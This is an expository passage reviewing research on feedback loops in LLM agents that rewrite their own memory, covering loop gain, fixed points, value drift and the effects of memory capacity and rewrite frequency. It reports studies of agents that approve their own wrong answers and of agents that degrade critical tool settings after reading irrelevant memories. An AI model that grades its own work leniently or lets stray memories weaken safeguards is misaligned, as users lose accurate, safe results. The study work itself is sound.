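A negative value means that the rule predicted the changes worse than their average would have. When Pokharel and Dantu tested the rule on the same runs they had fitted it to, all three models seemed to have anchors, with nearly the same estimated pull (0.34 to 0.36). Only Llama's anchors predicted new runs substantially better than rules without them. The other two models may have no anchor of this kind, or five rounds may be too few to locate it.

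### Why there might be a fixed point at all

A theory from the study of language predicts where the fixed point should be. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains in which each learner acquires a language from the previous learner. The learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible language before hearing any speech, and updates those probabilities on the speech it hears to get a posterior. It then picks a language at random according to the posterior and speaks it to the next learner.

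Griffiths and Kalish proved that the languages in such a chain come to follow the prior, whatever the first learner heard. To see why, suppose one learner's language already follows the prior. The next learner hears speech in that language and samples a language from the posterior, which is the probability of each language given that speech. Averaged over everything that learner might have heard, the posterior equals the prior, so another generation leaves the distribution unchanged. Alternating between sampling speech and sampling a language is a form of Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to draw samples from complicated distributions.

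This predicts a fixed distribution rather than a point where every run settles. Suppose a model's prior for the assistant's value score is a bell curve centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and a page conveys the previous score with an error of 0.5. The Bayesian rule gives the page a weight of 0.8 and the prior a weight of 0.2, so g is 0.8. Individual runs keep moving, but their average approaches 6 and their variance approaches 1. If pages conveyed the score more exactly, g would be closer to 1 and the original page would affect later scores for longer, though not forever.

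Griffiths and Kalish show that if the learner always picks the most probable answer instead of sampling, the end state depends on the amount of information passed on as well as on the prior. In the bell-curve example, g and the centre are still 0.8 and 6, but the variance settles at 0.44 instead of 1. This narrower spread would make the model's inclination look stronger than it is.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed the prediction in chains of people who learned mathematical functions from one another. It is less clear whether the prediction applies to language models. Perez and colleagues avoid the question by defining an attractor only as the fixed point of a repeated calculation, a definition that doesn't require the model to have a prior.

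### A false prior from coin flips

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the theory to GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. The software then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 made another prediction from the new age. They ran 100 chains for 12 rounds each and took the final predictions as GPT-4's prior for lifespans.

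In another task, GPT-4 read how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. For the next round, the software simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this pattern as GPT-4's prior, and it matches the results of similar experiments with people.

GPT-4 may not actually expect most coins to be completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025) offer another explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. Suppose the model has no prior and only scales up what it reads, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips contain 7 heads on average, so the expected proportion never changes and g is 1. Chance still moves each chain up or down. Once a chain reaches 0 or 10 heads it is stuck, because the model predicts 0 or 100 and every later flip comes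 out the same. All chains eventually end at one of these extremes, and Cui and Yu call this result a false prior.

An assistant's notes could produce the same artefact. Suppose the notes record only how many of the last ten suspicious payments the assistant held, and the assistant holds new ones at that rate. Of the copies that start at 7 out of 10, 70% will end up holding every payment and 30% will hold none. From the final behaviour alone, we might conclude that the model has a strong bias for or against holding payments, when it only copied the rate in its notes.

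Varying the start exposes the artefact. With a true prior, chains from every start end in the same distribution. With copying, the share that ends at 100% heads equals the starting proportion. Cui and Yu ran the coin task from different starts with six models:

| Model | Where the chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | At both extremes, in shares that depended on the start |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Around 50% heads from every start |
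| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly at low proportions from every start |
| GPT-4o | Near 100% heads from every start |
| Gemma-2-2B | Near 0% heads from every start |

GPT-4o-mini's results were close to what pure copying predicts. In the lifespan task, all six models ended in much the same distribution regardless of where they started, so the same model can copy in one task and rely on a prior in another.

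In a spread-start test, chains can all end in the same place without being pulled there, and this may have happened with GPT-4o. Its chains all ended at 100% heads, but Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting 0 heads, so chains could leave the bottom of the scale but not the top. If GPT-4o copied the proportion at every other level, the chains ended at 100% only because they could not get stuck anywhere else. To distinguish this from contraction, the experimenter should also check whether the gaps between starts shrink early on, while the runs are still far from the ends of the scale.

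### Do conversations about different topics end in the same place?

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports a test close to a spread start, using conversations. Two copies of a model debated a topic, such as zoos or the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one arguing in favour and the other against. The study covered seven models and 20 topics, plus shorter runs of Claude Opus. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remainder reflected style and approach more than subject matter.

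Each model's conversations tended to end in their own region. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds. But the regions are less distinct than the headline score suggests. That score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and Ko and Geiping count any value above 1 as separation. The squared distance already includes that spread, so the score can never fall below 1. Two equally broad regions in the same place would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. A test with shuffled labels is better evidence, and it shows that the endpoints group by model more than chance would produce, but only weakly.

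Self-play can end in a region typical of the model and still differ by topic. For each model, Ko and Geiping compared how far apart the 20 topics were at the beginning and at the end. The variance across topics shrank for three models, by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five, by 31% to 51% for four of them and by 159% for Claude Opus. They conclude that self-play doesn't generally collapse to a single endpoint.

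The growth may have causes other than amplification. The topic stayed in the prompt throughout, so it could keep pushing each conversation in its own direction. Most settings also had only one conversation per topic, so chance differences between conversations add to the differences between topics. A cleaner test would include the topic only in the opening message and run many conversations on each topic. The distance between topics, minus the noise floor, would then show whether the influence of the start grows or fades.

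The debates are also a rough test from both sides, on something closer to values. After every turn, each debater rated its agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved toward neutral whether they had started as supporters or opponents, as expected under contraction, but Grok stayed strongly supportive. When no sides were assigned, each model settled at its own level, with Grok above the midpoint and Claude Haiku below it.

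The partner also affected where a conversation ended. Two different models ended 24% closer together on average than they did when each talked to a copy of itself, with a range from −1% to 68% across the 17 pairs. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. So if two models took turns writing one notebook, the notebook might reach a different fixed point from the one either model would reach alone.

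## Can the strength of the feedback be measured from a single rewrite?

Following fifty runs through twenty rewrites takes a thousand of the agent's working days. A single-write test can estimate the loop gain from about a hundred. The experimenter prepares pages with known value scores and gives each page to several fresh copies of the agent. Each copy works for one day and writes one new page. The experimenter then plots the new scores against the old ones, and the slope is the loop gain.

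Suppose twenty copies read each of five pages and produce these averages:

| Score of the old page | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the new page | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.2 |

Each extra point in the old page's score adds 0.8 to the new page's score, so g is 0.8. The predicted fixed point is 5, where the line crosses the diagonal and the new score equals the old one. A curved plot may cross the diagonal several times. The slope at each crossing is the local loop gain, which shows whether runs approach that point or move away from it.

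Because the experimenter sets the old scores, the estimate avoids the bias of a regression over a single run. It is also precise, with a standard error of 0.007 for the slope when s = 0.2. But even small errors in the slope compound over many rewrites. Slopes of 0.986 and 1.014 are both within two standard errors of 1, and over twenty rewrites they would turn a gap of 1 into 0.75 and 1.32 respectively. The fixed point is hard to locate when g is close to 1, because the line is then almost parallel to the diagonal. At g = 0.95, an error of 0.05 in the height of the line moves the crossing by 1 point.

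The figure of 0.007 also assumes that all pages with the same score have the same effect, which is unlikely. If pages with equal scores lead to new scores that differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, five pages give a standard error of about 0.08, however many copies read them. Forty pages, eight per level, would reduce it to 0.03. So it's better to write more pages than to have more copies read each one.

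### Reading, writing and copying

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's loop with two equations. In one, the agent's action depends on what it reads from memory. In the other, the next memory depends on the old memory, the action and its outcome. The loop gain splits in the same way into a reading gain, which is the change in the agent's behaviour per unit of change in its memory, and a writing gain, which is the change in the new memory per unit of change in behaviour.

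If the old page affects the new one only through the day's behaviour, the loop gain g is the reading gain times the writing gain. With a reading gain of 0.9 and a writing gain of 0.8, g is 0.72, and a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.04 in ten rewrites. With a reading gain of 1.3 and a writing gain of 0.9, g is 1.17, and the same gap grows to 4.8 in ten rewrites. In the second case, the agent understates each day's behaviour in its notes, but it overreacts to those notes by more than enough to compensate.

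The company's assistant also sees the old page in the evening and can copy from it, which adds another path to the loop. The loop gain g is then reading × writing + copying. If the gains are 0.9 for reading, 0.8 for writing and 0.4 for copying, g is 1.12, so the loop amplifies differences even though each of the three gains is below 1.

The experimenter can measure each part separately. Scoring the day's decisions gives the reading gain. The experimenter measures the writing gain by giving the evening model the same old page each time with records of days when the agent behaved differently, and the copying gain by giving it the same record with different old pages. If the parts don't add up to the slope of the full test, the memory is influencing the next page in some other way, such as through a log the experimenter left out.

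### How strongly do agents react to what they read?

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured only the reading half of the feedback. Their agents read a few memories about a user's private life, such as a habit of rushing through meals, and then chose settings for a professional tool, such as how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before merging it. Although the memories had no bearing on the task, those of impatience, thrift and similar traits worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

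These are worst cases, because the researchers had a model revise each scenario to increase the effect. The agents also wrote nothing back, so the study can't give a loop gain. But it does show that the reading gain can vary enormously along the curve. In 21 scenarios about impatience, Dabas and colleagues kept the number of memories fixed and changed the share that were impatient:

| Model | Settings worsened, no impatient memories | 25% impatient | 100% impatient |
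|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | in between | 31% |

GPT-5.4's rate rose steadily, with an average slope of 0.24. Gemini's slope was about 3.2 up to a share of 25% and almost zero above that. A single straight line through Gemini's results would have a slope of roughly 0.66, which doesn't match either part of the curve.

If the share of impatient notes on each new page in a loop equaled the share of settings that the agent worsened, GPT-5.4 would settle at about 9% impatient notes. Gemini would settle near 89% from any start at or above 25%, where 25% means one or two notes in these memory sets. It's unclear what would happen from a lower start, because the study has no measurements between 0% and 25%. An experimenter who finds a jump like this between two levels should test more levels between them, because a border between two basins would lie there.

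### Slopes for 56 values

The broadest set of one-step slopes for values comes from *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026), which studied agents that read other agents' answers, not their own memory. For each of 56 values from a standard psychological survey, such as equality, wealth or obedience, a model answered ten yes-or-no questions after reading answers from five other agents, some of which had been instructed to endorse or reject the value strongly. A judge model scored all the answers from 0 to 10. The slope of the answering model's score against the average score of the answers it had read is the equivalent of a loop gain.

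Averaged over the values, the slopes were 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, so on average every model passed on only part of a difference. The slopes varied widely between values. In Qwen3-8B, values concerned with the welfare of others had lower slopes than those concerned with status, tradition or excitement.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether the slopes predict what happens over several steps. They arranged agents in layers of five, with each layer reading the answers of the one before, and pushed a value only in the first layer. If the slopes applied unchanged at every step, a value with a slope of 0.98 would keep 90% of the change after five layers, one with 0.59 would keep 7% and one with 0.28 would keep 0.2%. The change faded in the predicted order, slowest for the value with the highest slope and fastest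 for the one with the lowest.

That is encouraging, but three values are only enough to test the order. In a further check with six values and several network layouts, slopes from new questions correlated at 0.76 with the size of the effect on the final output. The rank correlation was only 0.54, which could easily arise by chance with only six values.

For single values, the slopes are often too uncertain to identify a regime. The highest in Qwen3-8B, for "preserving my public image", was 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.44. Over twenty steps, a slope of 0.73 would shrink a gap to 0.2% of its size, while a slope of 1.44 would multiply it by about 1,500. The slope may also depend on the level of the input. When the researchers estimated slopes separately from weak and strong perturbations, the two sets correlated at 0.55. They take this as a sign of stability, and sampling error would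 lower the correlation too, but the curves relating output to input could still bend considerably.

They also tried a more realistic task, in which one agent planned an essay, another drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner was told to hold a certain value. When that value was "national security", the essay scored 7 out of 7 at every stage, compared with 4 without the instruction. The slope of 0.81 measured for this value in the question task predicts a fall from 7 to about 6 by the final version. Either that slope doesn't apply to essays, or the essay became somewhat less extreme but still scored 7.

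### An agent that grades its own memory

In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes its own memory, although they tracked errors instead of values. The agent turned 1,534 questions into database queries. For each question, it looked up the four most similar questions it had already answered, wrote a query, judged whether the query was right and stored the query with that verdict. It could therefore approve a wrong query and later rely on it.

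Let p be the share of approved memories that are wrong. For the reading half, the researchers compared the agent's errors with the memories it had retrieved and estimated an error rate of

e = 0.32 + 0.38p.

For the writing half, they found that the agent approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. Among newly approved answers, the share that is wrong is then

q = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

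The fixed point, where q equals p, is at 0.45. It is stable if the slope of q against p is below 1 there. That slope, the loop gain, is the reading gain of 0.38 times the writing gain of 0.99, or about 0.38, so the loop contracts.

In the real memory, 42% of the approved answers were wrong. The model predicts 45% with feedback from memory and 28% without it. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that errors compound through the memory.

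The paper's control experiment casts doubt on this. The same agent without any memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If it approved wrong and right answers at the same rates as before, 43% of its approved answers would be wrong, which is at least as close to the observed 42%. The 28% figure is low because it starts from the agent's 32% error rate on questions whose retrieved memories were all sound, and those questions were probably easier than average.

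The reading gain of 0.38 has the same weakness, because a confusing database can cause both wrong memories and wrong new answers. The slope stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 within each of three difficulty bands, which is some evidence against this explanation, but three bands control only coarsely for difficulty. In a single-write test, the experimenter would set the memory instead of observing it, and would ask the agent the same question once with sound memories and once with wrong ones marked as correct.

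The stability condition also says less about safety than it may seem to. The researchers expect that an agent that relied more on its memory could cross the threshold, after which the memory would fill up with errors. With the approval rates they measured, this would happen without any instability. If the reading gain were 0.68 instead of 0.38, the fixed point itself would be at 100% wrong, with a loop gain of 0.81. The loop would still be contracting, but toward a memory in which every approved answer is wrong. (Independent checks on the agent's verdicts could lower the 76%, and the fixed point with it.)

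### When several values feed each other

So far, each value has had its own feedback loop. In a real page of notes, a change in one value may affect another. For example, an assistant that trusts its vendors more may also become quicker to release payments, and if those payments go smoothly, its trust may increase further.

Suppose that each of these two scores has a slope of 0.8 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The straight-line rule becomes a pair of equations:

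- next speed = constant + 0.8 × speed + 0.4 × trust
- next trust = constant + 0.4 × speed + 0.8 × trust

The four slopes form a matrix. If twins differ by 1 in both speed and trust, they differ by 1.2 in both after one rewrite and by 1.44 after two. If one twin is higher by 1 in speed and lower by 1 in trust, both gaps shrink to 0.4 after one rewrite. A test that varied and scored only speed would miss the growth in the first case, because it would give a slope of 0.8 and so predict contraction.

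The numbers 1.2 and 0.4 are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Each is the factor by which a rewrite multiplies a particular mix of differences without changing the mix's proportions. The eigenvalue largest in size takes the place of g. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) applies this rule to networks that repeatedly process their own internal state. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in size, the effect of the network's starting state dies out. If it is above 1, nearly all states close to the fixed point eventually move away from it.

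Over repeated rewrites, the gap between twins also comes to consist mostly of the mix with the largest eigenvalue, whatever the original difference was. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a model of this kind for a text generator that takes its own drafts as input, in which one direction fades more slowly than the others. For an agent with a notebook, a sentence about vendors could, many rewrites later, show up mainly as a difference in how fast the agent pays.

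To estimate the matrix, the experimenter changes one value at a time and scores every value after the agent rewrites its memory. Two values require four slopes, but 56 values would require 3,136. Liu and colleagues scored only the value they had changed, so their slopes can't rule out amplification through combinations of values.

A contracting loop can also look unstable at first when one score affects another. Suppose both scores have a slope of 0.8 on themselves, trust raises speed by 2 per point, and speed has no effect on trust. Both eigenvalues of the slope matrix are 0.8, so all gaps eventually vanish. Yet if twins differ by 1 in trust alone, their gap in speed grows from 0 to 2 after one rewrite and 4.1 after four, before it shrinks. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) makes the general point that the largest stretch possible in each step, averaged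 over a run, is only an upper limit on long-run growth. That limit cannot distinguish a chaotic loop from one that repeats a cycle.

### Are test pages read like real ones?

A single-write test needs pages at chosen levels, and the agent may react to those differently than to pages it wrote itself. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) shows how badly such a test can go wrong, again with agents that read each other. Each model had an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one neighbour's opinion as a number, and updated its own. The slopes ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with very narrow intervals.

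Yang then had groups of six copies debate in ordinary prose, and the slopes did not predict which groups would converge. The groups of Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models with the lowest slopes, ended within about 5 points of agreement. The DeepSeek group, which should have converged most readily according to the slopes, stayed about 60 to 75 points apart, as did the Gemini and Qwen groups. A slope measured under matching conditions, from the model's reaction to written arguments by a whole group, predicted the final spread much better, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models.

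Group size can also matter. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) measures how sharply an agent's choice between two options responds to the average opinion in its group. Groups fail to coordinate when this "majority force" is below 1, so a measurement on single agents indicates the regime of the group. However, the force generally weakens as groups grow, so a value from a small group can't be applied to a large one. Similarly, a result from a notebook page of five notes may not hold for a page of fifty.

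Dabas and colleagues also tested memories themselves. They gave agents either memories the researchers had carefully written or ones that memory software had extracted from conversations about the same habits. GPT-5.4 worsened 50% of the critical settings with the written memories and 35% to 41% with the extracted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro worsened 80% with the written memories and 71% to 73% with the extracted ones. The software may have failed to store or retrieve some memories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. In another test, the researchers swapped memories between scenarios about the same trait, so that the memories no longer shared words with the tool's settings. The effect fell by 15% for Gemini and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

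Forceful wording also affects the reader's score. In a control with ten values, Liu and colleagues told the other agents to sound very confident without mentioning any value. The score still varied by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the answers promoted or rejected the value.

The safest test pages are therefore ones the agent has written. The experimenter can start with artificial pages, let the agent rewrite each one once or twice during normal work, then score the rewritten pages and use them as the levels. A mixed page and a mild page can have the same score, so the set should include both kinds. A page that is forceful about something irrelevant is also worth including.

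### Predicting long runs from one write

A single-write curve is a prediction about long runs, and the way to test it is to make some. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, works out how far such predictions can be trusted. He replaces language-model agents with simple formulas fitted to their decisions and then simulates large societies with the formulas. If the formula is off by at most some fixed amount per step, the total error depends on the regime. For an error of 0.1 points per rewrite, the limits after twenty rewrites are:

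| Loop gain | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 5.7 |

When the loop contracts, the error never exceeds 0.5, but at g = 1.1 the prediction is useful for only about ten rewrites. A failed long-range forecast of an amplifying loop is therefore weak evidence against the curve, and the comparison should focus on the early rewrites.

Itkin also shows why applying a curved response to the average score gives the wrong result. If half of Gemini's runs have no impatient notes in memory and the other half have 50% impatient notes, the average share is 25%, for which the curve gives 88% worsened settings. The true average is about 48%, because the runs without impatient notes stay at 7%. The experimenter should instead simulate many separate runs, adding noise at each step with the spread that the single-write test found at the run's current level.

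Some effects don't appear within one write. If the agent saves a note in an archive and retrieves it ten sessions later, the next page contains no trace of it. A single write is also hard to interpret when the memory only grows, as the database agent's does, because each new answer changes the share of wrong ones only slightly. With 100 approved answers stored, a test of one write would find a slope of about 0.994, which looks like a random walk. Yet the model of Asadolahi and colleagues predicts that only about 21% of an early gap is left by the time the store reaches 1,200 answers. The slope of 0.38 describes how new entries depend on the whole store, so the experimenter also has to account for how slowly those entries change the store's makeup.

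A five-write test takes little effort and can show whether something the experimenter hasn't measured is carrying differences forward. If g is 0.8 and the page carries everything that matters, the slope from the first page to the fifth new one should be 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A slope of 0.6 would mean that something else preserves the difference, perhaps an archive or a value that nobody scored. If the slope is close to 0.33, the experimenter can simulate a thousand runs from starting pages not used to fit the curve. Before starting the real runs, they can record the predicted average, spread and share of runs in each basin after 5, 10 and 20 rewrites. None of these studies has done this for the values of an agent that writes its own memory.

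## What happens when memory capacity and rewrite frequency are changed?

A single-write test measures the loop gain for one setup. Developers also choose how long the agent's notes can be and how often the agent rewrites them, and both choices can change the gain. Shorter notes or more frequent rewriting could make the loop either more or less stable, and it is hard to guess which.

### Why both factors can work either way

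Suppose the company's assistant may keep only 200 words of notes. New lessons will often displace a planted sentence within a few rewrites, and twin runs then come back together. But the limit can also push out the page's original instructions. Say each new page's score is 0.3 times the score of the original instructions plus 0.7 times the score of the recent notes. While the instructions stay on the page, g is 0.7 and every run returns toward their score. Once they are gone, the recent notes have all the weight, so g is 1 and the score follows a random walk.

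Later rewrites can't restore the instructions unless the agent has another copy. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that when an agent repeatedly summarises its history, each summary is based on an earlier one and can only lose more information. A larger memory avoids this loss but also keeps more of the agent's past decisions for it to imitate. In Shimao and colleagues' committees, differences grew more slowly when each agent could read fewer past arguments.

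The effect of capacity on accuracy can indeed change sign. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retain or Consolidate?*, gave a model the evidence for a question either as raw records or as a generated summary, with the same token limit for both. At 32 tokens, the best kind of summary led to 52% correct answers and the raw records to 4%, because a typical record took 59 tokens and didn't fit. At 256 tokens, the raw records were ahead by 8 to 11 percentage points. With a second dataset, whose records were shorter, the summaries lost their advantage at a lower limit. Capacity therefore means little without the amount of material: a 500-word page is roomy for an assistant that handles three payments a day and cramped for one that handles three hundred. (These were single summaries, not repeated rewrites.)

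The effect of rewrite frequency is just as ambiguous, since each rewrite can correct the page or damage it. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation and had it rewrite its memory every night under a size limit. It then correctly answered 76% of the answerable questions about those days, with no downward trend for older material. Zou also corrupted 40% of each day's messages before the rewrite. The model left out corruption taken from *Moby-Dick*, and recall stayed the same. But it stored plausible wrong details as facts, and recall fell to 60%. A planted sentence about acting at once is much closer to a plausible detail than to *Moby-Dick*, so rewriting would probably preserve it.

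Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found much more damage. Over four rounds of consolidation by Gemma-4-31B, the share of memories in which the time of an event had changed rose from 8% to 70%, and the share that confused plans, possibilities and facts rose from 16% to 78%. They call these trends descriptive, because the set of memories also changed between rounds. Zou may have found less damage because the size limit in that experiment grew from 19,500 to 117,000 tokens over the ten nights, so the model seldom had to condense old entries.

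### Rewrites and tasks are two different clocks

Which rewrite schedule looks more stable can depend on whether the schedules are compared after the same number of rewrites or the same number of days. Suppose g, the fraction of a gap that remains after each rewrite, is 0.9 for an assistant that rewrites its page every working day and 0.8 for one that rewrites every fifth working day. After four rewrites each, 66% of an initial gap remains under the daily schedule and 41% under the five-day schedule, so daily rewriting looks less stable. Over twenty working days, however, the daily schedule makes twenty rewrites and leaves 12% of the gap, while the five-day schedule makes four and leaves 41%.

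Both comparisons are correct. Comparing per rewrite shows what a single rewrite does, and comparing per task shows what a user of the assistant would notice after a month. Switching between them can't turn contraction into amplification, because if g is below 1 per rewrite, its equivalent per task is below 1 too. But it can reverse the ranking of two schedules, so an experimenter should plot every result against both the number of rewrites and the number of tasks.

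The two plots can also show where the noise comes from. If it comes from the model's choice of words, each rewrite adds about the same amount however many days it covers. With s = 0.2 and g = 1, the variance between replicates after a hundred days is then 4.0 with daily rewrites and 0.8 with a rewrite every fifth day. If the noise comes from lucky and unlucky events, a rewrite every fifth day adds five days' worth at once, and the variance is 4.0 under both schedules. The variance curves of the two schedules therefore overlap when plotted against the number of rewrites if the noise comes from word choice, and when plotted against days if it comes from events.

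### What changes along with capacity and frequency

Neither factor is easy to change on its own:

| Factor | What changes with it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Length of the prompt | Pad the shorter page with neutral text |
| Capacity | Share of the memory that the agent reads | Show the whole memory, or fix the amount retrieved |
| Frequency | Number of rewrites after a given number of tasks | Compare at equal tasks and at equal rewrites |
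| Frequency | Amount of new evidence per rewrite | Add rewrites that come with no new evidence |

Retrieval can hide the effect of capacity. In *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), raising the memory limit from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens made little difference, partly because the software gave the model only a limited part of the memory. This result doesn't show that capacity is unimportant, because the agent never read the additional text.

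The last control in the table separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of learning. If the assistant rewrites its page five times in a row with no new record of the day, any change comes from the rewriting itself. The experimenter should also give the agents on every schedule the same tasks in the same order, so that they have all seen the same evidence by the end.

### Puzzles that an agent could solve before it took notes

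*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough experiment on rewrite frequency. Its agents write their own memory, but the memory holds lessons on how to solve tasks, and the agents are scored on task success rather than values. Most of the experiments use ARC-AGI Stream, a set of grid puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples.

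One experiment began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and then tried the same puzzles again. It solved 18 when it wrote the lessons in one pass over the whole set, but only 10 (52.6%) when it updated them after each puzzle for ten rounds through the set. Both methods used the same solutions, so the difference must come from how the model processed them.

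The two conditions also differ in the number of updates. Ten streamed rounds contain about 190, while ten one-pass rounds contain ten. The one-pass memory held up even after 50 rounds, but the streaming agent makes that many updates in fewer than three rounds. The experiment therefore can't show whether streaming does more damage per update or simply involves more updates.

The difference was smaller over ten repetitions, which averaged 70.0% for one pass and 55.8% for streaming, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 7.1 points. Part of the original fall probably came from the choice of puzzles, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time, with or without notes. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, its average over ten runs was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% is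 the most convincing result, because both averages come from agents with memory, so the choice of puzzles affects them equally.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of puzzles per rewrite, with ten runs for each setting. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory. When it had to rewrite its lessons after every batch, it scored as follows (approximate number of rewrites in brackets):

| Puzzles per rewrite | After 100 puzzles | After 200 puzzles | After 400 puzzles |
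|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% (100) | 41.0% (200) | 43.2% (400) |
| 8 | 38.4% (12) | 52.6% (25) | 47.8% (50) |
| 32 | 56.2% (3) | 50.4% (6) | 59.0% (12) |

After 400 puzzles, less frequent rewriting gives better scores. The number of rewrites is not the only cause, because after about twelve rewrites each, the agent with batches of 32 scored 59.0% and the agent with batches of 8 scored 38.4%. The agent with batches of 32 had by then seen four times as many puzzles. The scores also don't fall steadily as the number of rewrites increases.

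These repetitions also show roughly how the variance between runs changes with the number of rewrites. When the agent rewrote its memory after every puzzle, the standard deviation between runs was 3.0 points after 100 rewrites, 4.7 after 200 and 6.8 after 400. The variance therefore grew by a factor of 5.1 between 100 and 400 rewrites, compared with 4 for a random walk. However, with only ten runs, the 95% interval for that factor is roughly 1.3 to 21, and part of the variance comes from testing. When the agent could choose whether to write a lesson or keep the raw solution, the standard deviation hardly changed (3.1, 4.0 and 3.4).

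### Which part of the update does the damage?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the agent could see or do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. After 400 puzzles, the results were:

| Update rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
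| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper concludes that rewriting existing lessons is the most damaging single step, but the evidence for this is mixed. The scores for the three restricted rules are all multiples of 2 points, the value of one puzzle out of fifty, so each score probably comes from a single run. Only adding lessons raised the score by 6.8 points, which equals one standard deviation of the runs with free rewriting, so that gain could be due to chance. The larger gains are harder to attribute to chance.

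Hiding earlier lessons from the model prevents old mistakes from influencing new lessons. This raised accuracy by 20 points with one puzzle per update, but with eight puzzles per update it lowered accuracy by 8 points after 100 puzzles and by 2 points after 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier lessons help the model see where new material fits but also pass on their errors, which compound when updates are frequent.

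The last row is the raw-episode control, in which the model reads the original solutions without any lessons. Its accuracy did not decline as more puzzles arrived, so the solutions contained useful information that the lessons lost. The control also makes the prompt much longer, which might lower the score. To check the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with 400 or 3,200 unsolved puzzles. Going from 400 puzzles (about 99,000 tokens) to 3,200 (about 790,000) lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3.6 points. But with 400 puzzles it already scored just 28.2%, well below the 38.6% without memory in the main experiment, so the first 99,000 tokens may matter more than the rest.

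In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, agents' scores peaked near step 20 and then fell until step 100 under every limit on memory size that the researchers tried.

### A peak followed by a decline

The agents in those tests followed a fixed update procedure. Zhang and colleagues also let four stronger models manage their own memories, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete notes:

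| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved, peaked between steps 32 and 128, and then declined. Some decline from the best score is expected, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. If a score fluctuated around a constant level with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of eight readings would be about 7 points above that level. GLM and DeepSeek each fell 22 points, which is well beyond this, but the drops of 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 10 points for Sonnet are less clearly real.

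Under the straight-line rule with a constant, positive g, the average score can only move in one direction, so a rise followed by a fall means that at least two things are changing at different speeds. These might be useful lessons that accumulate quickly and false generalisations that accumulate slowly. A single loop gain would not describe such an agent, and an experiment that stopped at step 64 would miss the decline.

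Still, none of these results shows which regime the loop is in. A falling average could mean contraction toward a poor memory, a steady trend or amplification of early mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write a good memory and then let the smaller GPT-5-nano keep updating it. The memory became less useful, and they conclude that a strong memory is not a fixed point. That was evidently true for GPT-5-nano, but each writer may have its own fixed point, so a memory written by a better model could decline in this way even if the loop contracted.

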